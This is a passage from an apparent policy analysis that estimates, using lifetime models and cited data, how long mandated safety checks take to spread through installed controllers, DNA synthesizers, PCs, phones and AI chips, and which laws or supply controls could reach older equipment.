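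One duty, reporting, does cover old products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any severe security incident and any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that this duty continues after support ends, while the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. A manufacturer could therefore have to report an attack on a 20-year-old controller without having to fix the vulnerability.

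A modification is "substantial" if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. Ordinary repairs usually don't qualify, and neither do most security updates, unless they create risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for example by adding a connection that outsiders can reach. A new feature is more likely to count. The Act's introductory text, quoted by Springlex (2024), gives the example of a new input element that requires the manufacturer to check what users enter. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, advises companies to assess each case separately.

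These definitions could discourage owners from retrofitting a safety check. If the check had to contact an outside server to verify a proof, it would add the kind of connection that can make a modification substantial. The company that fitted it could then take on a manufacturer's duties, although the guidance limits those duties to the modified part if the change does not affect the security of the whole product.

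The Act separately exempts spare parts that are identical to the originals, made to the same specification, and supplied to repair products already on the market. A part that differs from the original must itself comply with the Act. The exemption means owners don't have to scrap a whole machine when one module fails. It could also let plants keep installing S7-300 modules made to a 1990s design until 2033, more than five years after the new rules take effect.

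### Coverage dates for controllers

The table applies the coverage formula to controllers, assuming constant sales and no compliance before the mandate date.

| Assumptions | Years to 50% coverage | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life 15 years, shape 3 | 7.7 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Mean life 15 years, shape 2 | 8.1 | 23.5 | 30.8 |
| Mean life 25 years, shape 3 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 39.3 |
| Mean life 25 years, shape 2 | 13.5 | 39.1 | 51.4 |

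With a mandate date of December 2027, half of all controllers would comply by about 2036 if they last 15 years on average, and by about 2041 if they last 25. Coverage would reach 95 percent between 2047 and 2067. Most of that 20-year range comes from not knowing how long controllers last on average, so a survey of plant records would improve the forecast more than a better formula.

Some controllers sold before the deadline will already meet the Act's requirements, which would bring all these dates forward, but exempt spare parts would delay them. If one in ten of the controllers plants installed each year were an identical spare of an old design, coverage would level off at 90 percent until the spares ran out.

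## Laboratory instruments and DNA synthesizers

Governments don't register laboratory instruments as they do cars, so instrument ages are at least as hard to establish as those of factory controllers. But a regulator may not have to wait for old DNA synthesizers to wear out, because the machines use up chemicals on every run and a rule can also apply to the sale of those chemicals.

### What is known about instrument ages

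The main national evidence on instrument lifetimes in the United States comes from surveys of university research instruments that the National Science Foundation ran several times in the 1980s and early 1990s. The surveys asked about age, cost, condition and use, but they left out private companies, and laboratories have since replaced much of the equipment. The foundation still collects figures on what universities spend on research equipment each year, but estimating lifetimes from spending also requires knowing how many instruments are in use.

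Trade magazines ask laboratory managers what they plan to buy and why, but the answers reflect first owners' plans, not how long instruments stay in use. Tax rules give only an accounting life, which is generally five years for research equipment owned by American companies.

Hospital scanners are better documented. COCIR, the European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment, publishes age profiles of the scanners in use. It recommends that at least 60 percent be no more than five years old and at most 10 percent be over ten. If the fleet stays the same size and scanner lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2, that target corresponds to a mean life of about 7.5 years. COCIR's members sell scanners, so real scanners probably last longer than the target implies. Exports of old scanners can make a national age profile understate service life, as with cars.

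Data on the ages of DNA synthesizers are missing. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac 2023), a study for the American security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists two product lines launched in 1993 and 1999 that were still on the market. Some units could therefore be about 30 years old, but launch dates don't show how many early units survive.

The estimate that these machines last 10 to 20 years on average is a guess. If their lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 2, a rule that applies only to new machines would cover 50 percent of the machines in use after 5 to 11 years and 95 percent after 16 to 31 years.

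### How instruments change hands

A drug company or a university's shared facility typically buys an instrument new and replaces it when a faster model appears. It may sell the old one to a dealer, auction it or give it to another laboratory. Start-ups that close often sell all their equipment at once. Smaller colleges, new companies and laboratories in poorer countries can then get instruments they could not afford new. Seeding Labs, a charity in Boston, ships donated equipment to universities in developing countries. As with used cars, new safety features reach secondhand owners last.

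Universities must keep a record of each instrument they buy with US federal grants, including its serial number, location and condition, and must check the inventory at least every two years. Researchers who combined these inventories could estimate what share of instruments their first owners still use after a given number of years. But each university keeps its own list and normally stops tracking an instrument once it leaves.

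Manufacturers can also lose track of where their machines are. The Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) quotes a disclosure about the BioXp, a machine that joins short pieces of DNA into longer ones. Its maker, Telesis Bio, discovered through an internal review in late 2021 that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries, possibly in breach of US export law. If a company selling expensive machines can miss such sales, a regulator can't assume that sales records show where the machines are now.

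### How a synthesizer works and where a check could act

A benchtop synthesizer is about the size of a small fridge. The user enters a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four bases of DNA. A computer passes the sequence to a microcontroller, which directs the pumps, heaters and other parts that build the strand one base at a time. In the older chemical method, each new base carries a cap that stops another from attaching. The machine adds a base, washes away the excess, removes the cap and repeats the cycle. Newer machines use enzymes in water, which avoids much of the chemical method's toxic waste and takes less skill to operate.

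These machines make short single strands of DNA, so making a whole gene means joining many of them. In 2023 no commercial benchtop machine could both make the strands and join them automatically. Carter and colleagues expected machines that could do both within two to five years, producing DNA up to about 7,000 base pairs long.

A regulator could place a check at several points:

- **The sequence.** The machine or an outside server compares the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones before synthesis starts.
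- **The user.** The machine runs only for people whose identity and employer the manufacturer or a licensing body has verified.
- **The reagents.** Suppliers sell the chemicals or enzymes only to approved customers.

This kind of sequence check is weaker than the permitted list Omohundro described, because it allows everything that doesn't match a known danger. It still acts at a useful point. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls synthesis a critical point of control because that is where a digital design becomes physical material.

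Carter and colleagues prefer screening by the manufacturer or a cloud server, which can use a current list and lets staff ask the customer about a match. Screening inside the machine would better suit customers who want to keep their sequences secret or run the machine offline, but in 2023 it was unclear whether the machines would have enough computing power, and no suitable screening program was available.

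The Institute for Progress describes a way to use central screening with offline machines. A central server screens the order and issues a digital certificate, which someone carries to the machine on a hardware token. SecureDNA, a screening project, has implemented this on benchtop devices. But the method only works if the machine can require the certificate, so it doesn't help with an old machine that will accept any sequence.

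### Machines already sold

The experts whom Carter and colleagues interviewed distinguished sharply between older and newer synthesizers. Makers of the older chemical machines can't see what customers synthesize, and many customers value that secrecy. Several suppliers sell reagents for these machines, and after installation the manufacturer may have little contact with the owner except for troubleshooting and repairs.

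Two newer machines, Telesis Bio's BioXp and DNA Script's SYNTAX, send the requested sequence to their manufacturers as part of normal operation. A manufacturer could therefore tighten screening on machines already in laboratories by changing its own server, which would be faster than waiting for owners to replace them. This would fall short of a hardware-level check unless a secured component in the machine also refused to run without the server's approval. Carter and colleagues describe screening as a "speed bump", partly because people may tamper with it.

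Many interviewees worried about resale. Older machines are hard to run and maintain, which limits demand for them on the used market. For newer machines, the study recommends that manufacturers screen each new owner before letting the machine operate, make users verify their identity periodically, and control the supplies and services it needs.

The most capable machines may still be few enough to track individually. Forecasters working with the Institute for Progress gave September 2028 as their median date for a benchtop machine that makes 5,000 base pairs. Their median forecast for worldwide sales, apparently up to 2030, was 54 such machines, with a middle range of 11 to 172. A regulator could contact every owner of so few machines. If a rule took effect before the first sale, no unprotected machines of this type would need to be replaced.

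In 2024, the SYNTAX cost $292,000 and the BioXp $418,700, so laboratories have good reason to resell these machines when they no longer need them.

### What the US and EU proposals would cover

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2023. According to the Institute for Progress's summary, manufacturers should screen buyers, build screening into the machine and include a way to track transfers to new owners. Sellers should also screen buyers of proprietary reagents. A separate White House framework covered purchases made with federal money, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, an executive order of May 2025 left that framework's status uncertain.

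Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make screening mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, presents the bill as a response to that order's request for legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or the equipment to make it, "including resellers". These companies would have to screen for listed sequences and verify their customers. Companies that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and individuals up to $500,000.

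The bill imposes no duty on a laboratory that keeps using a machine it already owns. It also leaves open whether a university that sells one surplus synthesizer counts as a reseller, and how a dealer could screen the sequences a customer later makes on an old offline machine. If the rules required every resold machine to have a working sequence check, sellers would have to upgrade such machines or withdraw them from the American market.

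That could shorten the rollout. If laboratories resold synthesizers after seven years and scrapped them after 18 on average, as in the earlier example, retiring every unprotected machine at its first resale would raise coverage to 95 percent in 11 years instead of 28. But some laboratories would keep a machine longer if they couldn't sell it. The bill covers only sales to people in the United States, so laboratories could still sell old machines abroad where export rules allow.

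The bill could weaken one existing safeguard, because its rules would replace earlier voluntary federal guidelines on synthesis screening, including the advice to track transfers and screen reagent buyers. That advice would lapse unless the Secretary wrote something similar into the new rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes two further bills, one to make screening mandatory and one to direct NIST to develop technical standards.

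In Europe, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Under the text published by the Council of the EU, benchtop synthesis equipment should contain an automatic mechanism to screen for dangerous sequences. Anyone who supplies such equipment, including companies, universities and laboratories, would have to check that the recipient has a legitimate need for it. This would not apply to institutions sharing a machine with their own staff. Unlike the Senate bill, the proposal would also cover supply to people outside the EU.

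The proposal's introductory recitals refer to the "use" of these products as well as their supply, which could bring in existing owners. But they don't make clear whether a laboratory would have to fit the mechanism to a machine it already has. That depends on Article 45, which sets the equipment requirements, and on the final wording. One batch of amendments to the European Parliament's draft report contains 255 (Publications Office of the EU, *Amendments 603-857*). Euronews (2026) reported in June that no European law yet regulated purchases of the materials concerned.

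| Measure | New machines | Resale | Machines that stay with their owner | Reagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2023 (voluntary) | Screening of buyers and sequences | Manufacturers should be able to track transfers | No general retrofit | Sellers should screen buyers of proprietary reagents |
| US Senate bill, 2026 | Sellers must screen | Names resellers | No duty on owners | Not mentioned |
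| EU proposal, 2025 | Automatic screening mechanism | Suppliers must check the recipient, including when the supplier is a laboratory | Depends on Article 45 | Not among the examples given |
| Export controls | Licence for exporting some machines | Licence for exporting some machines | No effect | Not covered |

The export controls follow a list agreed by the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods. The controls apply to machines that make continuous DNA longer than 1,500 bases, which excludes many of the older machines that make short strands.

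Carter and colleagues had gone further than the Senate bill by recommending that governments regulate the operation of benchtop machines as well as their sale. But this recommendation covered only machines that both synthesize and assemble DNA automatically, and none were on sale in 2023.

### Reaching old machines through their supplies

Suppose 1,000 synthesizers run only on cartridges from their manufacturer, and no laboratory stores more than six months' supply. If the manufacturer stopped selling cartridges for machines without a working safety check, all of those machines would be upgraded or idle within six months. With an average machine life of ten years and constant sales, turnover alone would replace 50 of the 1,000 in that time.

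The benchtop DNA synthesizers that cause the most concern seem to depend on proprietary reagents. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, compared eleven device families from nine vendors. Every device that could make at least 1,500 bases with little user skill or intervention relied on such reagents. The paper is a project submission written with Apart Research, and some of the devices were still in development, so the pattern needs confirmation.

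The Institute for Progress proposes tracking reagents much as American law tracks prescription drugs, with a record of the sender, recipient and date of every transfer. The records would show who is still buying supplies for an old machine, even if nobody reported its sale. Tracking would control access to the machine but would not reveal which sequences the owner makes.

Reagent controls are least effective on the oldest machines. Many suppliers sell the chemicals these machines use, and large DNA producers use the same chemistry, so limiting sales would affect many legitimate buyers. If 300 of the 1,000 synthesizers used these widely sold chemicals, the cartridge rule would not affect them. If those 300 had a mean life of ten years and the same spread of ages as the rest, about 60 would still be running ten years later.

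Dependence on one supplier can also end. Other companies may sell compatible cartridges once the patents expire, and suppliers in a country without the rule may not check their customers. If the manufacturer goes out of business and nobody else makes its cartridges, its machines will stop working whether or not they have a check. Laboratories that foresee this may prefer machines whose cartridges are sold by several suppliers, which would weaken the control in the next generation of machines.

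Service contracts give a manufacturer some influence over older machines, because the chemical models need skilled maintenance. The manufacturer could refuse to repair a machine until the owner registered it or accepted an upgrade. But a laboratory with its own technician or an independent repair company may not need the manufacturer, and a machine in good condition may run for years between major repairs.

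## Phones, computers and AI chips

Statisticians have estimated how long people keep phones, computers and household appliances because governments want to know how much electronic waste to expect. These estimates cover a device's whole life more often than estimates for laboratory instruments do.

### Household electronics

The United Nations guidelines *E-waste Statistics* (Forti, Baldé and Kuehr, 2018) give Weibull parameters for the lifetimes of more than 50 product groups. A device's "life-time" runs from first sale to disposal or export, including any second-hand use and time in storage. The table applies the coverage formula to the guidelines' values for the Netherlands, France and Belgium, assuming constant sales.

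| Product | Shape | Mean life (years) | Years to 50% coverage | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 1.56 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Laptops | 1.60 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Desktop computers | 1.58 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Flat-screen televisions | 2.01 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 16.2 |
| Fridges | 2.20 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
| Electronic toys, including drones | 1.43 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 8.4 |

Phones and computers have shape parameters below 2, so their lifetimes vary more than those of cars. If phones had a shape parameter of 2 and the same mean lifetime, they would reach 95 percent almost two years sooner.

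The toy group includes drones, electric trains and racing sets. Its mean of 4.1 years falls within the earlier guess of three to five years for consumer drones. The group for professional laboratory and control equipment has a mean of about 10 years, which is at the low end of the range assumed for DNA synthesizers and below the range for factory controllers. Both groups are too broad to confirm or rule out the estimates for these specific products.

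The guidelines give rougher values for countries outside the EU, with mean lifetimes of 5.1 years for phones, 7.8 for laptops and 9.2 for desktops. UNITAR-SCYCLE's *E-waste Statistics Guidelines (Third Edition)* has since updated some of the technical parameters.

### Second owners and drawers

*Quantifying total lifetimes of consumer products* (Amatuni, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) measures how much second owners add to a device's life. The researchers asked people about electronics they no longer used, then combined estimates of how long each owner kept a device and how likely each owner was to pass it on.

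In their phone data, for example, owners who threw their phone away had kept it for 3.7 years on average, and those who passed it on had kept it for 2.9. Across all the products, 38 percent of new devices went to a second owner, and 58 percent of second-hand devices were not passed on again. At those rates, a phone that is passed on lasts about another 3.2 years, so the mean lifetime of all phones is 0.62 × 3.7 + 0.38 × (2.9 + 3.2), or 4.6 years. The researchers' own result is 4.7.

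They also asked how long devices lay unused before the first owner disposed of them. The next table subtracts that time from the total and uses the UN shapes above to show how the choice of measure changes the forecast.

| Device | Sole owner's time | All owners, without storage | All owners, with storage | Years to 95% coverage under each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.9, 7.1, 8.8 |
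| Laptop | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 11.2, 12.3, 14.1 |
| Desktop | 7.6 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 14.1, 18.9, 21.5 |

Planners who used the sole owner's time with a desktop instead of its full lifetime would expect 95 percent coverage more than seven years earlier. The survey was small, with 102 to 141 reports for each of these devices, and four fifths of the respondents were American. The desktop result is also well above the UN figure of 9.2 years, although the phone and laptop results are close to the UN values.

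Devices probably spend more time in storage than the table shows, because the survey measured storage only for first owners. Thiébaud, Hilty and colleagues estimated in *Use, Storage, and Disposal of Electronic Equipment in Switzerland* (2017) that 40 percent of the country's electronic devices were in storage in 2014. If the numbers of devices in use and in storage stayed constant, an average device would spend 40 percent of its life in storage. Their count included headphones and DVD players, which people may store for longer than phones. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimates in its *Mobile Device Circularity Factsheet* (2026) that there are 10 billion unused phones worldwide, nearly seven years' production.

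Whether to count unused devices depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose a country has 100 phones. Of the 60 in use, 48 have the check, and of the 40 in drawers, 12 do. Coverage is 80 percent of the phones in use but 60 percent of all phones. The lower figure matters if somebody could avoid the check by taking an old phone out of a drawer.

Anyone who estimates coverage from sales figures will also overstate it if they count resold phones as new ones, because a resale adds no new hardware. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, a 2025 paper on how products spread, treats the rise in second-hand smartphone sales as a longer average phone life. According to Telecompetitor, phones at least five generations old made up 19 percent of the American second-hand supply in 2025, and their share had risen by three quarters since 2022.

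Holding times are not changing in the same direction everywhere. GSMA says people now keep a phone for about 3.5 years, up from around two a decade ago. But Umweltbundesamt's *Influence of the service life of products* (2020), a German government study of household electronics and appliances, found that first owners were using most of the product types it examined for less time than before.

### The security chip in Windows PCs

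The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the closest past example of a hardware security component that spread mainly as owners replaced their computers. It stores cryptographic keys in either a separate chip or a protected part of the processor. As a PC starts, the TPM records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. It can withhold the key to an encrypted disk if the fingerprints have changed, as they would if someone had tampered with the startup software. Unlike the device Tegmark and Omohundro describe, it doesn't check whether a command is safe.

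From 28 July 2016, Microsoft required new Windows 10 PC models to include TPM 2.0. This was a condition of Microsoft's certification, not a law, and models already on sale could continue without it. Windows 11, released on 5 October 2021 according to Comptoir Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026), required TPM 2.0 to run. Quick Online Tips' *Windows 10 Security Updates Extended to 2027* (2026) lists its other requirements, including a supported processor, enough memory and storage, and Secure Boot, a feature that blocks unapproved startup software.

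The processor rule excluded more PCs than the TPM rule did. With few exceptions, Microsoft's list of supported processors starts at Intel's eighth generation (late 2017) and AMD's Ryzen 2000 series (2018), so a laptop sold in early 2017 could have a working TPM 2.0 and still fail the processor rule.

The next table compares the formula with what is known about PCs. It uses the UN lifetimes for countries outside the EU. The lower figure in each range is based on desktops and the higher on laptops. The table assumes that every new PC had TPM 2.0 from July 2016 and a supported processor from mid-2018.

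| Date | Formula: has TPM 2.0 | Formula: has supported processor |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 51–59% | 34–40% |
| October 2025 | 77–85% | 66–75% |
| October 2026 | 82–89% | 72–81% |

In 2021 Lansweeper, a company that inventories organisations' computers, examined Windows devices in about 60,000 organisations, and its results provide a check on the first row. It found that 44 percent of the workstations had a supported processor, slightly more than the formula gives. About 52 percent passed the TPM test, 19 percent failed it, and 28 percent had no TPM that Lansweeper could detect or had one that was switched off. The share with the hardware was therefore between 52 and 81 percent, and the formula's range starts at the lower figure.

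Estimates for later years vary widely. In 2023 the research firm Canalys expected 240 million PCs, about a fifth of the total, to be unable to move to Windows 11. In November 2025 a Dell executive put the number at 500 million out of roughly 1.5 billion, or about a third, and said another 500 million could upgrade but had not. The formula gives 25 to 34 percent for that date, which is closer to Dell's estimate. Dell has a reason to estimate high because it sells replacement PCs, but Canalys may have counted only PCs that owners would throw away, which would make its estimate lower.

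The formula implies that 11 to 18 percent of PCs still lack TPM 2.0 in October 2026, and that another 8 to 10 percent have it but fail the processor rule. Counting all the PCs that can't run Windows 11 would therefore overstate how many lack TPM 2.0.

### After Windows 10 support ended

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, but the PCs that ran it kept working. CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026) cites StatCounter estimates, based on website visits, that Windows 10's share fell from 43.8 percent in September 2025 to 27.8 percent a year later, while Windows 11's rose from 52.9 to 71.5 percent.

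Normal turnover can't explain all of that 18.6-point rise. With mean lives of 7.8 to 9.2 years, owners replace only 11 to 13 percent of PCs a year, and some of those they replace already run Windows 11. The rest must have come from early replacement and from upgrades of PCs that already had the right hardware. Some buyers brought their purchases forward. CNews reports that PC shipments rose by 8.2 percent in the quarter before the deadline, and that a year later Microsoft's sales of Windows to PC makers were down 27 percent.

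Microsoft also made it easier to keep old machines. *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse* (Bowden, 2026) reported in June 2026 that home users could get security updates until 12 October 2027, a year longer than planned. WTOP News' *Data Doctors* (2026) advised owners of PCs that can't run Windows 11 to use the extra year to plan a replacement. Businesses have to pay for the updates, and TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026) reported that their fee doubles each year, from $61 per device to $122 and then $244.

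Organisations have moved off Windows 10 faster than home users. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) puts Windows 10's share at 16.9 percent in July 2026. That figure comes from Lansweeper (*One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10*, TechSpot, 2026), so it describes organisations' computers.

The remaining machines often have the right hardware. According to the Russian article *74 миллиона устройств в Европе работают на Windows 10*, the research organisation Fraunhofer Austria found 74 million Windows 10 devices in the EU in a study for Refurbed, a seller of refurbished electronics. It expected 41 million of them never to move to Windows 11. Only about 2.8 percent of the business devices technically could not upgrade, although the share among private devices was much higher. Slow purchasing, testing and a shortage of IT staff held back most of the businesses.

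According to Lansweeper, as reported in ServerNews' *ESU на носу* (2026), the PCs left on Windows 10 are mainly those where paying for updates is cheaper or easier than replacing the hardware they are tied to. A PC can meet every Windows 11 requirement and still run a laboratory instrument or factory machine whose software needs Windows 10. The long life of that equipment then keeps the computer in service too.

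Windows 7 suggests how the last users of an old system may give it up. TechRadar reported that it made up 24.9 percent of Windows installations when support ended in 2020, and 9.6 percent after three years of paid updates. Two months later its share was 3.7 percent. The end of the updates seems to have prompted owners who had paid rising fees for years to switch, though shares this small are not very reliable when estimated from web traffic.

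### Present but switched off

Lansweeper's 28 percent shows why a count of components can differ from a count of working checks. Many processors sold before 2021 contained a TPM that was disabled in the PC's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. This was common on motherboards for people who build their own PCs. After Microsoft announced the Windows 11 requirements, motherboard makers released firmware updates that switched the TPM on. Microsoft's 2016 rule required makers to ship new models with the TPM enabled, but allowed exceptions for some custom-ordered business machines.

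Even an enabled TPM may protect nothing. Windows 10 can run without using it, and it has no disk key to protect if the owner never encrypts the disk. It can also be faulty. In 2017 researchers found that TPMs with chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been generating weak keys. Those keys were unsafe until the owner updated the firmware and replaced them.

Coverage can mean the share of PCs that contain a TPM, the share where it is enabled, or the share where it protects something. If 85 percent of PCs contain a TPM and a tenth of those TPMs are switched off, 76.5 percent of PCs have one enabled. The difference between installed and enabled matters more for a check that blocks commands, because owners have a reason to turn it off. PC owners can usually disable the TPM in the firmware settings, so a safety mandate would need to remove that option.

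Reuse creates a similar uncertainty for phones. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether a phone's hardware-backed security survives repurposing. If it doesn't, a phone built with a check could lose it partway through its life.

### How long AI chips last

Several proposals put the check in the AI chip instead of in actuators such as drones or synthesizers. A check on the chip could stop a dangerous program from sending commands to any machine, old or new. It would not stop commands from people or from programs running on chips without the check.

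In 2024 Meta reported that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model about 220 times in 54 days. The training used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so this is a yearly rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips. If every fault had destroyed a chip and the rate stayed constant, the chips would still last 11 years on average. Many faults need only a restart or a repair, so breakdowns alone would not make these chips short-lived unless the failure rate rises steeply with age.

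*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) is the one good study of how AI-type chips survive over many years. It analysed more than 100,000 chip-years of records from an American government machine with 18,688 GPUs and found that reliability depended heavily on cooling. The operators had to rework the GPU assemblies more than once, but the machine ran for nearly seven years, and its remaining GPUs were in service until the laboratory shut it down in 2019. Lifetimes vary less when operators retire whole clusters at once, so a Weibull shape parameter of 3 or more may suit these chips better than 2.

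A data centre with limited power may earn more by replacing chips that still work, because newer ones can do more with the same electricity. In 2024 a newsletter quoted an unnamed Google engineer as saying that heavily used data-centre GPUs last one to three years, though Google said the comment did not reflect its experience.

Cloud companies have kept some chips much longer. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80 chips from 2016 to 2023 and its V100 chips from 2018 to 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in November 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. These examples show that chips can last this long, but companies are more likely to mention chips that have lasted well. A chip may also stay in use after its rental service ends, because the owner may sell it or use it for something else.

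### The dispute over depreciation

Cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over a fixed number of years. Alphabet and Microsoft both lengthened this period from four years to six in the early 2020s. Meta extended the period to five and a half years in 2025 and expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some of its servers because of the pace of AI development.

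Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that AI chips have a true useful life of two to three years. He estimated that large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' depreciation periods of four to six years matched real use, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and spreads their cost over six years, said its A100s were fully booked.

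Both sides had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and the companies report higher profits when they assume longer lives. But a chip can outlast its accounting life. A five-year-old chip that earns too little to justify its book value can still run a harmful program. If Burry was right about the accounts, cloud companies might replace chips sooner, but the old ones could go to smaller firms or to buyers abroad. The rental evidence therefore matters more for coverage than the accounting periods do, and it suggests a mean life of at least four years. No published survival curve covers the current generations of chips, so four and six years are working assumptions.

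### Chips already sold

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to detect forbidden training of large AI models. Each data-centre chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the owner's account of the training run. The scheme needs trustworthy firmware on the chips and a record of who owns them.

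A chip sold before the rule took effect could join the scheme if its hardware could prove that it was running the approved firmware. If it couldn't, inspectors would have to monitor it some other way or wait for its owner to replace it. An owner who kept a few thousand such chips unregistered could train AI models on them undetected, even after most registered chips had the required feature.

The US Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, concerns chip smuggling. As introduced, it would require advanced AI chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would start 180 days after the bill became law. Owners of chips already abroad could keep them without the mechanism, but the chips would need it before being resold. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that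 a chip they had sold was in the wrong place or had been tampered with. Chips sold and used inside the United States would not need the mechanism.

Other bills would control access to chips instead of requiring a new component. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress a say over chip exports to certain countries. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed the same month, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. It could therefore restrict the use of installed chips of any age.

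A location check may not have to wait for chips to be replaced. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install. It would work first on the company's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking at options for the two previous generations. Verifying a location is much simpler than verifying a proof that a program is safe, so chips that can run the location check might not be able to verify such proofs.

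### Counting chips or computing capacity

A mandate would reach half of the AI chips in use in 2.2 years if chips last four years on average, and in 3.2 years if they last six, assuming constant sales and a Weibull shape parameter of 2. Cars and controllers would take far longer. Sales of AI chips have been growing very quickly, which shortens the wait further.

Coverage by computing capacity rises faster still, because new chips do more work than older ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips had been growing 2.3-fold a year. It had earlier found that the performance of a typical chip doubles every 2.3 years, or about 35 percent a year. Together, these figures imply that the number of chips sold grows by about 70 percent a year. To calculate coverage by capacity, the formula uses growth in capacity sold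 instead of growth in chip sales.

| Mean life and measure | Years to 50% coverage | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, chips, constant sales | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 4 years, capacity, constant chip sales | 1.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 years, chips, recent growth | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 years, capacity, recent growth | 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 years, chips, constant sales | 3.2 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| 6 years, capacity, constant chip sales | 1.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
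| 6 years, chips, recent growth | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 6 years, capacity, recent growth | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Nvidia's product history gives a rough test of the capacity figures. Its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, began shipping in volume in late 2022. Epoch AI estimates that about two years later, Hopper chips made up 77 percent of the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips. If capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, the capacity added in the last two years would be at least 81 percent of the total.

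In the last row, coverage by capacity reaches 95 percent after just over three years, but mostly because total capacity has grown 14-fold. The uncovered 5 percent equals 70 percent of the capacity that existed on the mandate date. Most of the chips from that date are still running and available to anyone who could run a dangerous program on them. With a four-year mean life, about half of them would remain when coverage reached 95 percent.

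The rows with recent growth also depend on data centres continuing to buy chips at a very high rate. If sales levelled off soon after the mandate date, coverage would be closer to the figures in the slower-growth rows, and owners short of new chips might keep their old ones longer.

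## What makes a rollout slower or faster than turnover

The coverage dates so far are counted from the mandate date, mostly on the assumption that the rule doesn't affect when owners retire old machines. But the mandate date can come many years after a government decides to act, and the rule can lead people to buy, repair or scrap equipment earlier or later than they otherwise would.

### From law to full compliance

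The American rear camera rule is an example of the wait before a mandate date. Congress ordered the rule in 2008 to stop drivers from reversing over people, especially small children, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published the final version in 2014 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility*).

| Date | Step | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Congress enacts the law | – |
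| December 2010 | NHTSA proposes a rule | 2 years 9 months |
| February 2011 | Legal deadline for the final rule | 3 years |
| April 2014 | NHTSA publishes the final rule | 6 years 1 month |
| May 2016 | 10 percent of new vehicles must comply | 8 years 2 months |
| May 2017 | 40 percent must comply | 9 years 2 months |
| May 2018 | All new vehicles must comply | 10 years 2 months |

The Department of Transportation postponed its own deadline four times. It first wanted more time for public comments and hearings, then for tests with a wider range of drivers and vehicles. Finally, NHTSA looked for real accidents involving vehicles that already had cameras and found only two.

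Manufacturers then got 48 months to comply, the longest period the law allowed. Until May 2018, their cameras only had to show the required area behind the vehicle. The rules on image size, response time and durability came later, because NHTSA wanted to spare manufacturers the cost of redesigning equipment outside their normal product cycle.

The gradual start made little difference to coverage. The two years that required 10 and 40 percent compliance together added half a year's worth of compliant vehicles, so the schedule had roughly the same effect as a full mandate starting in November 2017.

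NHTSA expected the whole fleet to have cameras by about 2054, 46 years after the law and 36 years after full compliance. With a mean vehicle life of 20 years and a shape parameter of 2, the formula gives 98 percent coverage after 36 years, even if no vehicle built before full compliance had a camera.

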